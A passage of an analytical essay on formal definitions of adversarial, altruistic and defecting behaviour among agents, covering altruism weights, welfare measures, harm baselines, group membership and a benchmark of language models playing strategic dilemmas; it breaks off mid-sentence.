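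A single weight also applies equally to all other agents, whereas a company may be friendly to a partner and hostile to a rival. *Utility-based Model for Classifying Adversarial Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems* bases its five categories of behaviour on the interaction stance, which Lisý, Jakob and colleagues define formally to capture how an agent's relationships with others influence its decisions. They propose using it to define norms of behaviour and to describe the social configuration of a whole system. One simple way to write such a configuration is to replace α with a separate weight α_ij for each ordered pair of agents. The weights α_ij and α_ji can differ, since A may wish B well while B is indifferent to A.

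An agent's attitude can also be hard to recognise from what it tells others. *MDP-Based Analysis of Agent Interactions*, a 2025 study of agents that share their plans, points out that an agent may mislead another agent either to help or to hinder it. The study therefore classifies messages separately by truthfulness and by intent.

### An adversary that values lost welfare

The adversary in Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, is an outsider who watches two players in a prisoner's dilemma and values the difference between what they could have had and what they get:

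u_D = U_ideal − U_actual.

Here U_ideal is the players' total payoff from mutual cooperation. With the link-sharing payoffs, the adversary gets 0 if both programs cooperate, 1 if only one does, no matter which, and 4 if neither does. As long as U_ideal is fixed, the adversary ranks the outcomes exactly as an outsider would who put the same negative weight on both programs' payoffs.

The two preferences can lead to different choices when U_ideal changes over time and the adversary can choose when to make cooperation collapse. In Hirota's model, the adversary's payoff is the loss it causes, counted once, at the collapse. Suppose two players get 3 each from cooperating this month and will get 8 each next month, while mutual defection always gives them 1 each. A collapse is worth 4 to the adversary now and 14 next month. If it values next month's gains at 90% of today's and has to give up 2 now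 to keep the opportunity open, waiting is worth 0.9 × 14 − 2, or 10.6. This is more than 4, so the adversary should give up the 2 and wait, unless waiting without giving it up would be worth even more.

Hirota's adversary keeps the opportunity open by influencing how much the two players care about each other. Both defect if they care very little and cooperate if they care a great deal. For some payoffs, though not the link-sharing ones, there is a range in between where either outcome can be an equilibrium, so the players may cooperate today but stop if they lose confidence in each other. The adversary tries to keep them in this range.

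If the players would otherwise have stopped cooperating, the adversary's payment leaves them better off that month and the adversary worse off. Judged by those effects, the act is altruistic. An operator who classified agents by their acts would therefore consider the adversary altruistic until the month of the collapse, while one who classified them by their preferences would consider it hostile throughout.

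Hirota presents this adversary as an ideal type, not as a description of any real person or organisation. He also applies the idea to social media algorithms that maximise engagement, which may keep users in conflict without any hostility. This stretches the definition too far, because the lost welfare is a side effect of maximising engagement. The algorithm's behaviour may be harmful, but its objective is not hostile in the sense of a negative α.

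### When agents care about each other's utility

The formula so far puts a weight on other agents' payoffs. But someone who cares about a friend may also care about whatever the friend cares about, including the friend's children. This means putting the weight on the friend's effective utility instead. If the friend feels the same way, each utility depends on the other:

V_1 = u_1 + α_1 · V_2
V_2 = u_2 + α_2 · V_1.

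Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the payoffs are 4 and 2. Counting each other's payoffs once gives utilities of 5 and 4. But each agent is now better off than the other had assumed, so the utilities rise to 6 and 4.5, then to 6.25 and 5, and so on. They settle at 6.67 and 5.33. Solving the two equations together gives the same answer directly:

V_1 = (u_1 + α_1 · u_2)/(1 − α_1 · α_2) = (4 + 0.5 × 2)/(1 − 0.25) = 6.67,

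and likewise V_2 = (2 + 0.5 × 4)/0.75 = 5.33.

*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) works out when such equations have a usable solution. For two agents, the product of the weights must not equal 1. If both weights are 1 and the payoffs are 4 and 2, the first agent's utility must be 4 more than the second's and the second's 2 more than the first's, which is impossible. If the product is greater than 1, a solution exists but makes no sense. With weights of 2 and the same payoffs, the utilities are −2.67 and −3.33, and both fall further if either payoff rises. Economists exclude such cases by requiring coherence, which for two altruists means that the product of their weights is less than 1.

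The same condition explains why Laskowski found no satisfactory way to describe a game between two malicious players or two kind ones. He calls a player malicious if it defines its aim as the opposite of the other player's aim, and kind if it adopts the other's aim as its own. A game with one malicious player is easy to describe, because that player's utility is the negative of its opponent's. Two malicious players have V_1 = −V_2 and V_2 = −V_1, so the product of the weights is (−1) × (−1) = 1. Any pair of opposite numbers satisfies both equations, and neither equation contains a payoff that could determine which pair is right. Two kind players, with V_1 = V_2 and V_2 = V_1, have the same problem.

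When each of n agents puts the same positive weight α on the utility of every other agent, the equations are coherent only if α is less than 1/(n − 1), so larger groups require smaller weights. A weight of 0.5 works for two agents but fails for three, and for eleven agents it must be below 0.1.

An agent can also care indirectly about another agent's payoff, through a third agent. Suppose A puts a weight of 0.5 on B's utility, B puts a weight of 0.5 on C's, and C cares only about itself. A's utility is then u_A + 0.5 · u_B + 0.25 · u_C, so A will make small sacrifices for C because C's gains raise B's utility. If both weights are −0.5, A's utility is u_A − 0.5 · u_B + 0.25 · u_C. A still puts a positive weight on C's payoff, but now because C's gains lower B's utility.

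Bell and Keeney objected in 2009 that including another person's utility in one's own counts the same benefit twice. When a couple go out for dinner, his enjoyment pleases her, her pleasure pleases him, and so on without end. They proposed counting only the other person's direct benefit instead. Simon and colleagues respond that solving the utility equations together avoids the endless calculation, much as one can find a Nash equilibrium without working through a sequence of replies.

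With two agents and coherent weights, double counting does not change either agent's choices. The first agent's utility is u_1 + α_1 · u_2 divided by a positive constant, so the agent ranks outcomes as it would if it cared about the other's payoff rather than the other's utility. Double counting does matter when adding up utilities to measure social welfare. In the example, the utilities add up to 12, but the payoffs add up to only 6. If the weights were unequal, the payoff of the agent the other cared about more would also count more in the total.

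Two people who care about each other can still rank outcomes differently, as Simon and colleagues point out. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.5, the first person prefers payoffs of 4 and 2 to payoffs of 2 and 4, and the second prefers the reverse.

### The objection that every altruist is self-interested

An altruist in this model takes the action that maximizes its own utility, V_i. It therefore seems to be doing only what it most wants, which would make it self-interested. If this argument is sound, no agent can be altruistic, and the sign of α only describes a difference in tastes.

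One can describe any agent with consistent preferences as maximising some effective utility function, so we can't learn what an agent wants from the statement that it maximises its own utility. An agent is self-interested in the useful sense only if its effective utility is its own payoff. In *Rational fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) calls the view that every utility maximiser is self-interested "definitional egoism", and argues that it requires only that a person be internally consistent.

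Sen's own argument reveals a gap in this answer. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, say that the argument depends on separating three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. People act from sympathy when other people's fortunes affect how well off they feel. They act from commitment when they do something they think right even though another choice would have left them better off. In Sen's example, a person made ill by the thought of torture has sympathy for the victims, while a person who feels no worse for knowing about it, but thinks it wrong and is ready to help stop it, has a commitment.

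The altruism weight does not distinguish sympathy from commitment. Suppose two people each give up 2 so that a stranger gains 6, and both choose as if they put a weight of 0.5 on the stranger's gain. That gain adds 3 to each one's effective utility, which is more than the 2 they give up. For the sympathetic person, the 3 may be real satisfaction, leaving them 1 better off. For the committed person, the 3 only describes the choice, and they end up 2 worse off. Sen regarded action from sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, since it relieves one's own pain or adds to one's own pleasure. The self-interest objection therefore has some force against sympathy, even after one separates payoff from utility, but much less against commitment.

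The two people might also behave differently if they could avoid finding out what happened to the stranger. The sympathetic person would then avoid most of the distress, and perhaps no longer make the sacrifice, but the committed person would have the same reason to help as before. Simon and colleagues mention that people can also value the act of contributing, a motive that can look the same from outside. Someone who gives for that reason may be disappointed to learn that another donor has already met the need, whereas someone who cares about the recipient's payoff should be pleased.

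Sen complained that economists expect one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". Payoff and effective utility distinguish a person's interests from their choices, but they don't separately represent the person's welfare or their view of what they ought to do. To describe commitment, *Rational Fools* replaces the single ranking with a structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. For example, a person might rank outcomes separately by their own payoff, by how the outcomes would make them feel, and by duty. They might think it best to act on the duty ranking, even if they sometimes act on the payoff ranking.

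A simple program has no feelings, so it cannot act from sympathy in Sen's sense. But it can still help another program by following a rule, without putting any weight on the other's payoff. Suppose program A has promised to back off every other minute, and does so even when B has nothing to send, which lowers A's payoff by 2. B gains nothing, so no weight on B's payoff, however large, can explain A's choice. If A's effective utility included a term for keeping promises, A would be maximising that utility, but it would still have given up 2 for a reason unrelated to either program's payoff.

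## Whose welfare counts, and compared with what

Altruism weights and social welfare both involve adding one agent's payoff to another's. This assumes that the payoffs are in the same units, but an agent's preferences don't determine the units of its payoff.

### Units of payoff

A utility function represents an agent's preferences, including its preferences between gambles. Suppose program B is indifferent between getting half its data through for certain and an even chance of getting all or none of it through. The utility of half must then be midway between the utilities of none and all. Utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for none, half and all meet this condition, as do 0, 50 and 100, or 100, 105 and 110. B's preferences therefore determine its utility function only up to a positive scale factor and a shift, much as the same temperature has different values in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

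Suppose A does something that raises its own utility by 4 and lowers B's by 10, so welfare falls by 6. If we measure B's utility in units ten times larger, B loses only 1 and welfare rises by 3. In units ten times smaller, B loses 100 and welfare falls by 96, which is 24 times A's gain. B's preferences are the same throughout, but A's act looks mildly wasteful in the first case, beneficial in the second and plainly adversarial in the third. Adding a constant to all of B's values doesn't cause this problem, because B still loses 10.

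Some labels don't depend on the units. Whether an action is self-interested depends only on the actor's own payoffs, and the labels in the biologists' table stay the same under rescaling when there is one recipient. But rescaling can change whether an action counts as cooperative, competitive or adversarial under the 2005 definitions.

The usual solution is to measure everything in money. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) states the general condition that utilities are comparable if a single good, real or hypothetical, can serve as the unit for all of them. Once we choose that good, each agent's scale is fixed and only an additive constant remains free. But if the agents' preferences differ too much, no such good exists, however we rescale their utilities. Money also has the familiar drawback of measuring what an owner would pay. If a bank would pay $1,000 to avoid a delay and a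 hobbyist would pay $10 to avoid losing a year's work, delaying the bank counts as a hundred times worse than destroying the hobbyist's work.

A designer can instead normalise the utilities, giving each agent 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that this stops an agent from dominating the total by reporting enormous values. Without normalisation, an agent that reported the highest value for every item would receive all of them. However, normalisation also gives an agent with little at stake as much weight as one that could lose everything. Whether an action raises or lowers welfare can also depend on outcomes that never occurred. Suppose A's payoffs range over 8 units and B's over 40, and an action raises A's payoff by 4 and lowers B's by 10. A gains half its range and B loses a quarter of its own,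 so welfare rises by 0.25. If B's worst outcomes become impossible and its range shrinks to 10, the same action loses B its entire range, and welfare falls by 0.5.

The members of a group can also agree on weights. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if each member and the group as a whole choose consistently between gambles, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's choices maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Changing the units of utility makes no difference as long as the weights change to match. If B's units become ten times larger, B's weight must too. But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine what the weights should be. For robots, an engineer can choose them, as in the work on Hamilton's rule. Agents with different owners would have to negotiate, and whoever could most easily do without an agreement would probably get a larger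 weight.

Pareto comparisons avoid the problem because they require only that each agent can rank outcomes for itself. However, an operator who relied on them alone could object only to acts that hurt someone and helped nobody. When A gains 4 and B loses 10, neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other, and the same is true of any theft that benefits the thief. Letting agents pay one another helps. Endriss and colleagues prove that agents who accept only deals that benefit them can then negotiate their way to the allocation with the highest total utility. Without payments, they are guaranteed to reach only a Pareto optimal allocation.

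The group's preferences must rest on some comparison between agents if they are to settle real conflicts. Burt summarises the relevant results in *Modelling conflict*. Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. Giving each person a numerical utility doesn't help if those numbers can't be compared between people. If gains and losses can be compared, the group can add up people's utilities. If the group can also tell who is better off, it can take account of inequality as well.

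### Sum, minimum and product

Even with agreed units, there are several ways to combine payoffs into a single number. Besides the sum, the best known are the minimum (the payoff of the worst-off agent) and the Nash product (the payoffs multiplied together). Suppose A can give B some of its time on the link, and B has more data waiting.

| A's choice | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum | Minimum | Product |
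|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its share | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Give up a little | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 32 |
| Give up most of it | 2 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 24 |

A acts altruistically when it gives up most of its share, and the act is cooperative if welfare is the sum of utilities. If welfare is the minimum, the same act is irrationally adversarial because it lowers welfare from 5 to 2 and leaves A with 3 less. If welfare is the product, A should have given up only a little.

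If we measure B's payoffs in units ten times larger, they become 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. The sum is now highest when A keeps its share, and the minimum is highest when A gives most of it up, which swaps the two measures' earlier results. The product is still highest when A gives up a little, because the change divides every product by ten. But the ranking by product depends on where we set each agent's zero. If we add 10 to each of B's original payoffs, the products are 75, 72 and 44, so the product is highest when A keeps its share. Adding 10 raises every sum equally, so the ranking by sum stays the same.

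Endriss's slides show that these are general properties. Among measures that treat all agents alike and always favour Pareto improvements, only the sum gives a ranking that doesn't depend on where each agent sets its zero, and only the product gives one that doesn't depend on each agent's scale. The product also requires positive payoffs. If two drivers each get −10 from a crash, the product is 100, so the crash would wrongly rank as a very good outcome.

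Philosophers treat the choice of measure for human societies as an ethical question, but Endriss and colleagues argue that for software agents it is a technical design decision. If several owners jointly paid for an observation satellite, each should get a fair share of its time, so the minimum may be appropriate. In an online market, where the agents have little obligation to each other, the sum is a better measure of the profit they generate. *Welfare Engineering in Practice* calls this approach "welfare engineering" and mentions an "elitist" measure, which favours outcomes where the most successful agent does very well. That might suit a team of robots searching for one missing person, since only one has to succeed. A robot that took batteries from slower teammates could raise welfare by this measure, although it would look adversarial by the sum or the minimum.

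How often the choice matters depends on which games the agents play. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 1,535 stories about risks from AI, each based on one of six two-player games. The language model GPT-5.1 picked out 604 entries that involved strategic interaction from 1,612 in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of such risks. It matched each entry to games that might fit and wrote 1,816 stories, 85% of which passed a further check by the same model. In one story, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The story describes the consequences in words, and the tested model doesn't see the numerical payoffs behind them.

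Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, all released by the end of 2025. Each model chose separately for both players, and the result counted as socially optimal if it maximized the players' total payoff. On average, 61% of results were socially optimal, ranging from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The average was 47% in the prisoner's dilemma, 77% in Chicken, and 47% in Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Failures in that game can come from poor coordination, so the 39% of results that were not optimal overall do not measure selfishness.

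The models' choices depended heavily on how the game was presented. When they saw only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, without a story, they defected about 91% of the time. In a separate test of six models, adding a trusted mediator who privately advised both players raised the share of optimal outcomes by 31 percentage points.

Cobben and colleagues avoided the problem with negative payoffs by measuring each player's payoff from its lowest value in the game. The sum, the minimum and the Nash product picked out the same best outcomes in 90% of the scenarios, and differed only in Chicken. They differed there because Chicken often has an outcome where only one player gives way and the total is at least as high as when both do. For example, payoffs of 5 and 1 have the same sum as 3 and 3, but a lower minimum. The two totals were equal in 33% of the Chicken scenarios, and the unequal outcome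 had the higher total in another 6%.

The measures agree more because of the payoffs in these six games than because of how the measures are defined. In four of the games, both players do better in some matching outcome than in any mismatched one, so any measure that ranks Pareto improvements higher will rank a matching outcome first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the measures agree because mutual cooperation has the highest total in all 490 scenarios. In the version where a lone defector gets 7, the sum is highest when one player exploits the other, but the minimum is highest under mutual cooperation.

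Cobben and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the exact payoffs. They redrew the numbers 1,000 times per scenario while keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes and, in the prisoner's dilemma, the condition on totals. The outcome with the highest total changed only in Chicken, in 67% of draws. But they applied the same change to both players, so the test does not address how to compare one player's units with another's. If B's payoffs in the link-sharing game are multiplied by ten, mutual cooperation has a total of 33 and the outcome where B exploits A has 50. Cobben and colleagues argue that the games' symmetry puts both players on a common scale and so justifies equal weights. That is reasonable for an invented story, where the author decides what each side has at stake, but two real companies or states would first have to establish that their stakes were equal.

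### What the act is compared with

Suppose B has lost a database and A holds a spare copy. Sending it would raise B's utility by 10 and leave A's unchanged, but A doesn't send it. This is adversarial under the 2005 definition, because A had an alternative that was 10 better for the group and no worse for A. If the baseline is A doing nothing, A has done no harm. If the baseline is what B could expect, whether A has harmed B depends on whether A had agreed to keep backups for B. The table adds a case in which A sends half the database, worth 5 to B, and shows how much better or worse off B is than under each baseline.

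| A's act | Best alternative | Doing nothing | What B could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing, no agreement | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends nothing, despite an agreement | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Sends half, no agreement | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Sends half, despite an agreement | −5 | +5 | −5 |

Comparing what A does with its best alternative creates a duty to help whenever A would give up little and others would gain enough. Many people would accept such a duty, but "adversarial" is an odd word for an agent that is only indifferent. The comparison also puts A in the same category as a program that gained nothing by deleting the database. An operator would probably want to block that program, but might get A to help by offering a small reward.

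The do-nothing baseline separates these two cases, but it is not always clear what doing nothing means. A drone that does nothing on a collision course flies into the other drone. A program that has locked a shared file can keep everyone else out by doing nothing.

Philosophers face the same problem when they define harm. On the most widely accepted account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula by comparing the act with a chosen default action. Given what actually happened, the harm is the expected value of

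max(0, U_default − U_actual),

where U_actual is the person's utility and U_default is what it would have been under the default action. Because the formula counts only cases where the default would have been better, benefits in other cases cannot cancel the harm.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a measure based only on expected payoff rates them equally. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 does no harm, because nobody who dies after receiving it would have lived without it. Half of the 20% that treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Half of the 80% it cures would otherwise have died, so its expected benefit is 0.4. The difference of 0.3 equals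 the gain in survival over no treatment.

Richens and colleagues do not offer a general rule for choosing the default. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, the natural default is that he gets no gift, so she has not harmed him. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. A passing bystander who doesn't treat a patient does no harm, though they add that this failure may still be morally reprehensible. A doctor who omits a treatment that clinical guidelines require harms the patient. By this reasoning, A's refusal to send the database is harmful only if A had some duty to send it.

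Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome that leaves them below that level and is worse for them than the outcome some alternative would have caused. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The payoffs and causes are the same in both places, so only the default can explain the difference. Without a default, their definition would count every failure to make someone better off as a harm, much as the 2005 definition does when the forgone benefit is large and withholding it saves the actor little.

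Each approach has trouble with some cases. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a standard medicine to a patient who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took it, so there is no harm under Richens and colleagues' formula. Richens and colleagues would answer that the default should be no treatment when the question is whether the medicine did harm. They object to judging harm by whether someone ends up below a set level of utility, because a lottery winner who loses half the prize to a thief may still be well above that level. Beckers and colleagues can raise the default for lottery winners, since they allow it to vary with the context, but then whether something counts as harm depends mostly on which default is chosen.

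They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what the parties disagree about. In another of their examples, a self-driving car heading for a stationary vehicle swerves into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer's model includes only two options, swerving and doing nothing, and doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely. Bob says the car could also have alerted him, and that he would then have avoided both the fence and the vehicle. The 2005 definition also depends on a list of the agent's possible actions, so whoever draws up that list can decide the verdict.

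Beckers and colleagues' treatment of causes also reveals a gap in the 2005 definition. Suppose A crashes B's server with an attack, a moment before an attack by C that would have crashed it anyway. With C's action held fixed, welfare would have been just as low if A had done nothing, so A's attack is not adversarial under the 2005 definition. In Beckers and colleagues' test, certain facts can be held fixed when considering what would have happened without A's attack, including the fact that C's attack did not crash the server, which was already down. The server would then have kept running without A's attack, so A's attack caused the crash and harmed B.

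Holding facts fixed can also make an act look worse. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. Bob is $1 worse off because of Alice if we hold fixed that Eve stole nothing, but $1 better off if we allow for what Eve would otherwise have done. They think Alice harms Bob in this case, but would not harm him by shooting him to save him from being tortured to death, even though the two cases have the same causal structure. The modeller therefore has to choose which effects count, as well as the default.

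Of the three baselines, what the other agents can expect seems the most useful for an open system, provided "expect" refers to what they are entitled to, not what they predict. If everyone predicts that A will flood the link every evening, a predictive baseline would excuse the flooding. Published rules and agreements can establish what agents owe one another, but only in situations their writers foresaw. Rehák and colleagues also planned to add shared norms to a later version of their definition, mainly to reduce uncertainty about how other agents would act.

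### Who belongs to the group

Welfare also depends on whose payoffs go into the total. Suppose two hauliers agree to charge their customers a high price. Each can keep to the agreement or undercut the other.

| | Haulier A | Haulier B | Both hauliers | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the high price | 9 | 9 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| A undercuts B | 12 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Both charge a low price | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

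If B keeps the high price, A can get 12 by undercutting B or 9 by keeping to the agreement. Keeping to the agreement is altruistic towards B, which gets 9 instead of 2, and it is cooperative if only the hauliers' welfare counts. If the customers' welfare counts too, the same act lowers welfare from 30 to 24 and leaves A 3 worse off, so it is irrationally adversarial if a loss of 6 is large enough to count as adversarial. The hauliers are playing a prisoner's dilemma, and the customers are better off if the hauliers fail to cooperate.

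Rehák and colleagues allow for this by noting that an agent can be adversarial in relation to a particular community. By default, they use the whole community of agents in the system, which still leaves out people who are affected by the system but have no agent in it. The scores in *GT-HARMBENCH* have the same limitation, because "socially optimal" there refers to the two players' total payoff. In one story, two AI companies decide whether to restrict the use of their models for political manipulation. In another, two psychiatrists decide how carefully to explain the risks of a drug trial. The total leaves out the voters and patients because they are not players. Mutual cooperation would probably benefit them too in these stories, but the scoring method would also reward two companies for fixing prices.

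Burt separates conflict within groups from conflict between them. In a simple version of his model, everyone has an ideal outcome on a single scale, such as a price. The best price is the average of these ideals, weighted by how much each person should count, and the actual price is the average weighted by power. Suppose the hauliers all want a price of 10, the customers all want 4, and the two groups should count equally. The best price is 7, but if the hauliers have 90% of the power, the actual price is 9.4. The deviation of 2.4 comes entirely from the imbalance of power between the groups, because everyone within each group agrees. In Burt's model, the welfare lost is proportional to the square of the deviation.

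A designer could also leave the suspected agent's payoff out of the total. This partly solves the problem of units. If A gains 4 and B loses 10, welfare falls whatever the units, because only B's payoff counts. But then no benefit to A can justify a cost to B, even if A delays B's backup by a second to send a fire alarm.

Deciding whose welfare counts is also harder in open systems, where owners can add agents at will. If an owner splits one program into ten and divides its payoff among them, the sum of raw utilities doesn't change. But if the designer normalises each program's utility to a range from 0 to 1, the owner's wishes count ten times as much as before.

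## Zero-sum games, defection and measures of how far interests agree

Under the 2005 definition, an adversarial action must lower social welfare. No action can change welfare in a constant-sum game, so neither player in a zero-sum game can act adversarially, even though game theorists routinely call the two players adversaries.

Suppose programs A and B share a link with a capacity of 10, and each uses whatever the other leaves. If A takes 9 and leaves B with 1, the total is 10, the same as if each had taken 5. Every action open to A gives the highest possible welfare, so all of them, including taking 9, are cooperative in the 2005 sense. Now suppose A can also disrupt the link, which gives A 5 and B 1. B gets the same as when A took 9, but the total falls to 6 and A gets less than it could have taken. The disruption is therefore adversarial if a loss of 4 is large enough.

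Game theorists use "adversary" for a player whose interests oppose another's. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a two-player zero-sum game as one where the environment returns a single number and negates it for the opponent. The 2005 definition is about wasted value, and it can apply even to players who want the same thing. In a common-payoff driving game, for example, if one driver keeps right while everyone else keeps left, that driver and any driver they meet each get 0 instead of 1. Keeping right is irrationally adversarial here because it lowers welfare and gains the driver nothing.

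Rehák and colleagues therefore restrict their model to games in which the total can vary. They assume that conflict destroys value, which it cannot do in a game where the total is fixed. They acknowledge that a real system can become purely competitive, for instance when agents want something they cannot divide. No behaviour in such a system would count as adversarial under their definition, as long as the struggle itself did not reduce the total.

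Whether a game is constant-sum also depends on the units of payoff. If we multiply B's payoffs in rock–paper–scissors by ten, the total payoff is −9 when A wins and 9 when B wins. The players' interests are as opposed as before, but when A wins instead of drawing, it now gains 1 and lowers welfare by 9.

In a constant-sum game with three or more players, the players are not necessarily all opponents. Three programs that each get 4 from a link with a capacity of 12 are playing a constant-sum game, but two of them can both gain by excluding the third and taking 6 each.

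### Defection as a gain at the group's expense

People apply the word "defecting" loosely to many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, turned the loose idea, gaining at the expense of the group, into a definition that covers any finite game. Let s be what all the players are currently doing, and s_−i everyone's part in it except player i's. Give each player j a weight w_j that is zero or more. Player i's action a is a defection against s if

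u_i(a, s_−i) > u_i(s) and Σ w_j · u_j(a, s_−i) < Σ w_j · u_j(s).

So player i gains by switching to a, and the weighted total falls. Turner says that players cooperate when they keep to s although one of them could defect. The weights might come from a social agreement or from bargaining. Four results follow almost directly from the definition:

- In a constant-sum game with equal weights, nobody can defect, because no switch changes the total.
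- In a common-payoff game, nobody can defect whatever the weights, because a switch that benefits one player benefits them all.
- Nobody can defect against a Nash equilibrium, because no player gains by switching alone.
- A Pareto improvement is never a defection, because the weighted total cannot fall if nobody loses.

Joel Leibo, another AI researcher, compared the first two results to the proverb that all is fair in love and war. The zero-sum result holds only when the players' payoffs are weighted equally. If B's payoff counts double, a move that transfers 1 from B to A lowers the weighted total by 1, so it counts as defection even though it is good play for A.

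Players can also defect without any real conflict of interest. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag, which they can only catch together, and hare. Both get 4 if they both hunt stag and 2 if they both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 3. Both prefer to hunt stag together. But suppose the first hunter has only a 40% chance of hunting stag. The second then expects 2.4 from hare and 2.2 from stag, and switches to hare only because of doubt about the first. The switch lowers the expected total from 5.6 to 4, so it is a defection. It may well be rationally adversarial too, since the group loses 1.6, eight times the 0.2 that the second hunter gains.

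In Chicken, defection may be possible only within a narrow range of probabilities. Suppose a driver who swerves always gets 0, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and each gets -10 if they crash. Going straight raises a driver's expected payoff only if the other is more than 10/11 (about 91%) likely to swerve, and it lowers the expected total only if that probability is below 21/22 (about 95%). Going straight is therefore a defection only between these two probabilities. Above 21/22, it raises both the driver's expected payoff and the expected total.

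### Where defection and adversarial action differ

The following table applies both definitions to three acts. The first two are from the link-sharing game, where A's alternative is to cooperate. The third is vandalism that lowers the vandal's utility by 1 and the victim's by 10.

| Act | Change in actor's payoff | Change in total | Defection? | Adversarial in the 2005 sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
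| Defecting on a cooperator | +2 | −1 | Yes | Hardly, since the actor gains more than the group loses |
| Defecting on a defector | +1 | −3 | Yes, if the actor was cooperating before | Depends on the thresholds |
| Vandalism | −1 | −11 | No | Yes, irrationally |

Turner's definition of defection requires the agent to gain, while Pěchouček's definition of adversarial behaviour requires it to gain little or nothing. The two overlap only when an agent does a lot of harm for a small profit. Turner's definition covers the ordinary selfishness that Pěchouček wanted to exclude when he rejected the broader version of his own definition, but it leaves out the vandal, the clearest adversary of the three. An operator worried about both selfish agents and vandals would need both definitions.

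The two definitions also use different baselines: Turner compares an act with what the player was doing before, while the 2005 definition compares it with anything the player could have done. If both programs are already sending at full rate, neither is defecting under Turner's definition, because mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. An operator who looked only for new defections would therefore find none, even though the link was in its worst state. The 2005 definition still holds each program responsible for not backing off, because it could have done so.

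In the version of the game where a lone defector gets 7, switching from cooperation to defection against a cooperator raises the total payoff, so it is not a defection in Turner's sense, but the same switch against a defector still counts as one.

It is possible to fix the labels for the whole game instead. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), which extends a framework by Peña and Nöldeke, calls two actions C and D a cooperate–defect pair if three conditions hold:

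- both players do better when both play C than when both play D
- a player of C does at least as well against C as against D
- a player of D does at least as well against C as against D

At least one of the last two comparisons must be strict. Keeping to full rate then always counts as "defect", whatever the other program does and whatever either did before, and it still does when the lone defector gets 7. This matches ordinary usage better, but it doesn't measure how much harm a particular act did.

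### The dispute over weights and broken agreements

Critics objected that Turner's definition depends on weights that nobody can supply. One gave the example of a person who finds that a neighbour isn't home, leaves some potatoes and takes some milk. Whether this is trade or theft depends on the rate of exchange. A nearby market would settle the rate, but two people on a desert island have no market. The same critic described two people who played an unequal prisoner's dilemma many times. One thought it fair to defect sometimes so that both ended up with similar totals, while the other thought they should both always cooperate. The first player didn't regard these defections as antisocial, but the second punished them by defecting too.

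Turner replied that the definition determines what counts as defection once the weights are given, but not which weights are fair. The critic thought this left too much undecided, because anyone can excuse an act by claiming to have more at stake than the others.

The critic proposed using the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto optimal outcomes, instead. A player who drives a hard bargain stays on the frontier, while one who knowingly makes a move that leaves both players worse off than necessary does not. This test needs no weights and takes account of what the player believed. But Turner pointed out that exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma usually leads to a Pareto optimal outcome. The test would therefore usually miss the standard example of defection, which makes it a poor definition of defection, though it might still be useful for detecting spite.

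Another critic wanted to define defection as profiting from breaking the strategy that a coalition expects its members to follow. Turner asked whether a member would be defecting if the group had agreed that nobody gets any of some resource and the member then proposed equal shares, which would benefit everyone. The critic said yes, unless the agreement made an exception for Pareto improvements.

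The price-fixing hauliers are an example of how breaking an agreement can occur without harming the group. When A undercuts B, A gains and the hauliers' total payoff falls, so A defects in Turner's sense if only the hauliers' payoffs count. If the customers' payoffs count equally, the total rises, so A has broken its agreement without defecting.

The second critic also pointed out that the result about Nash equilibria fails once groups can act together. The hauliers' price war is a Nash equilibrium, since either would lose by raising its price alone. If they raise their prices together, both gain, but the total for everyone falls. This matches the informal idea of defection as gaining at the expense of the wider group, but Turner's definition considers only one player's switch at a time. Price-fixing is a common harm, so a definition for open systems should probably cover it.

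### How well one player's choice serves another

Turner also asked for a number that would place any two-player game between the extremes of constant-sum and common payoff. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, answered with a formula for how far B's choice serves A. Hold A's action a fixed, and compare what A gets with the worst and best that B could have given it:

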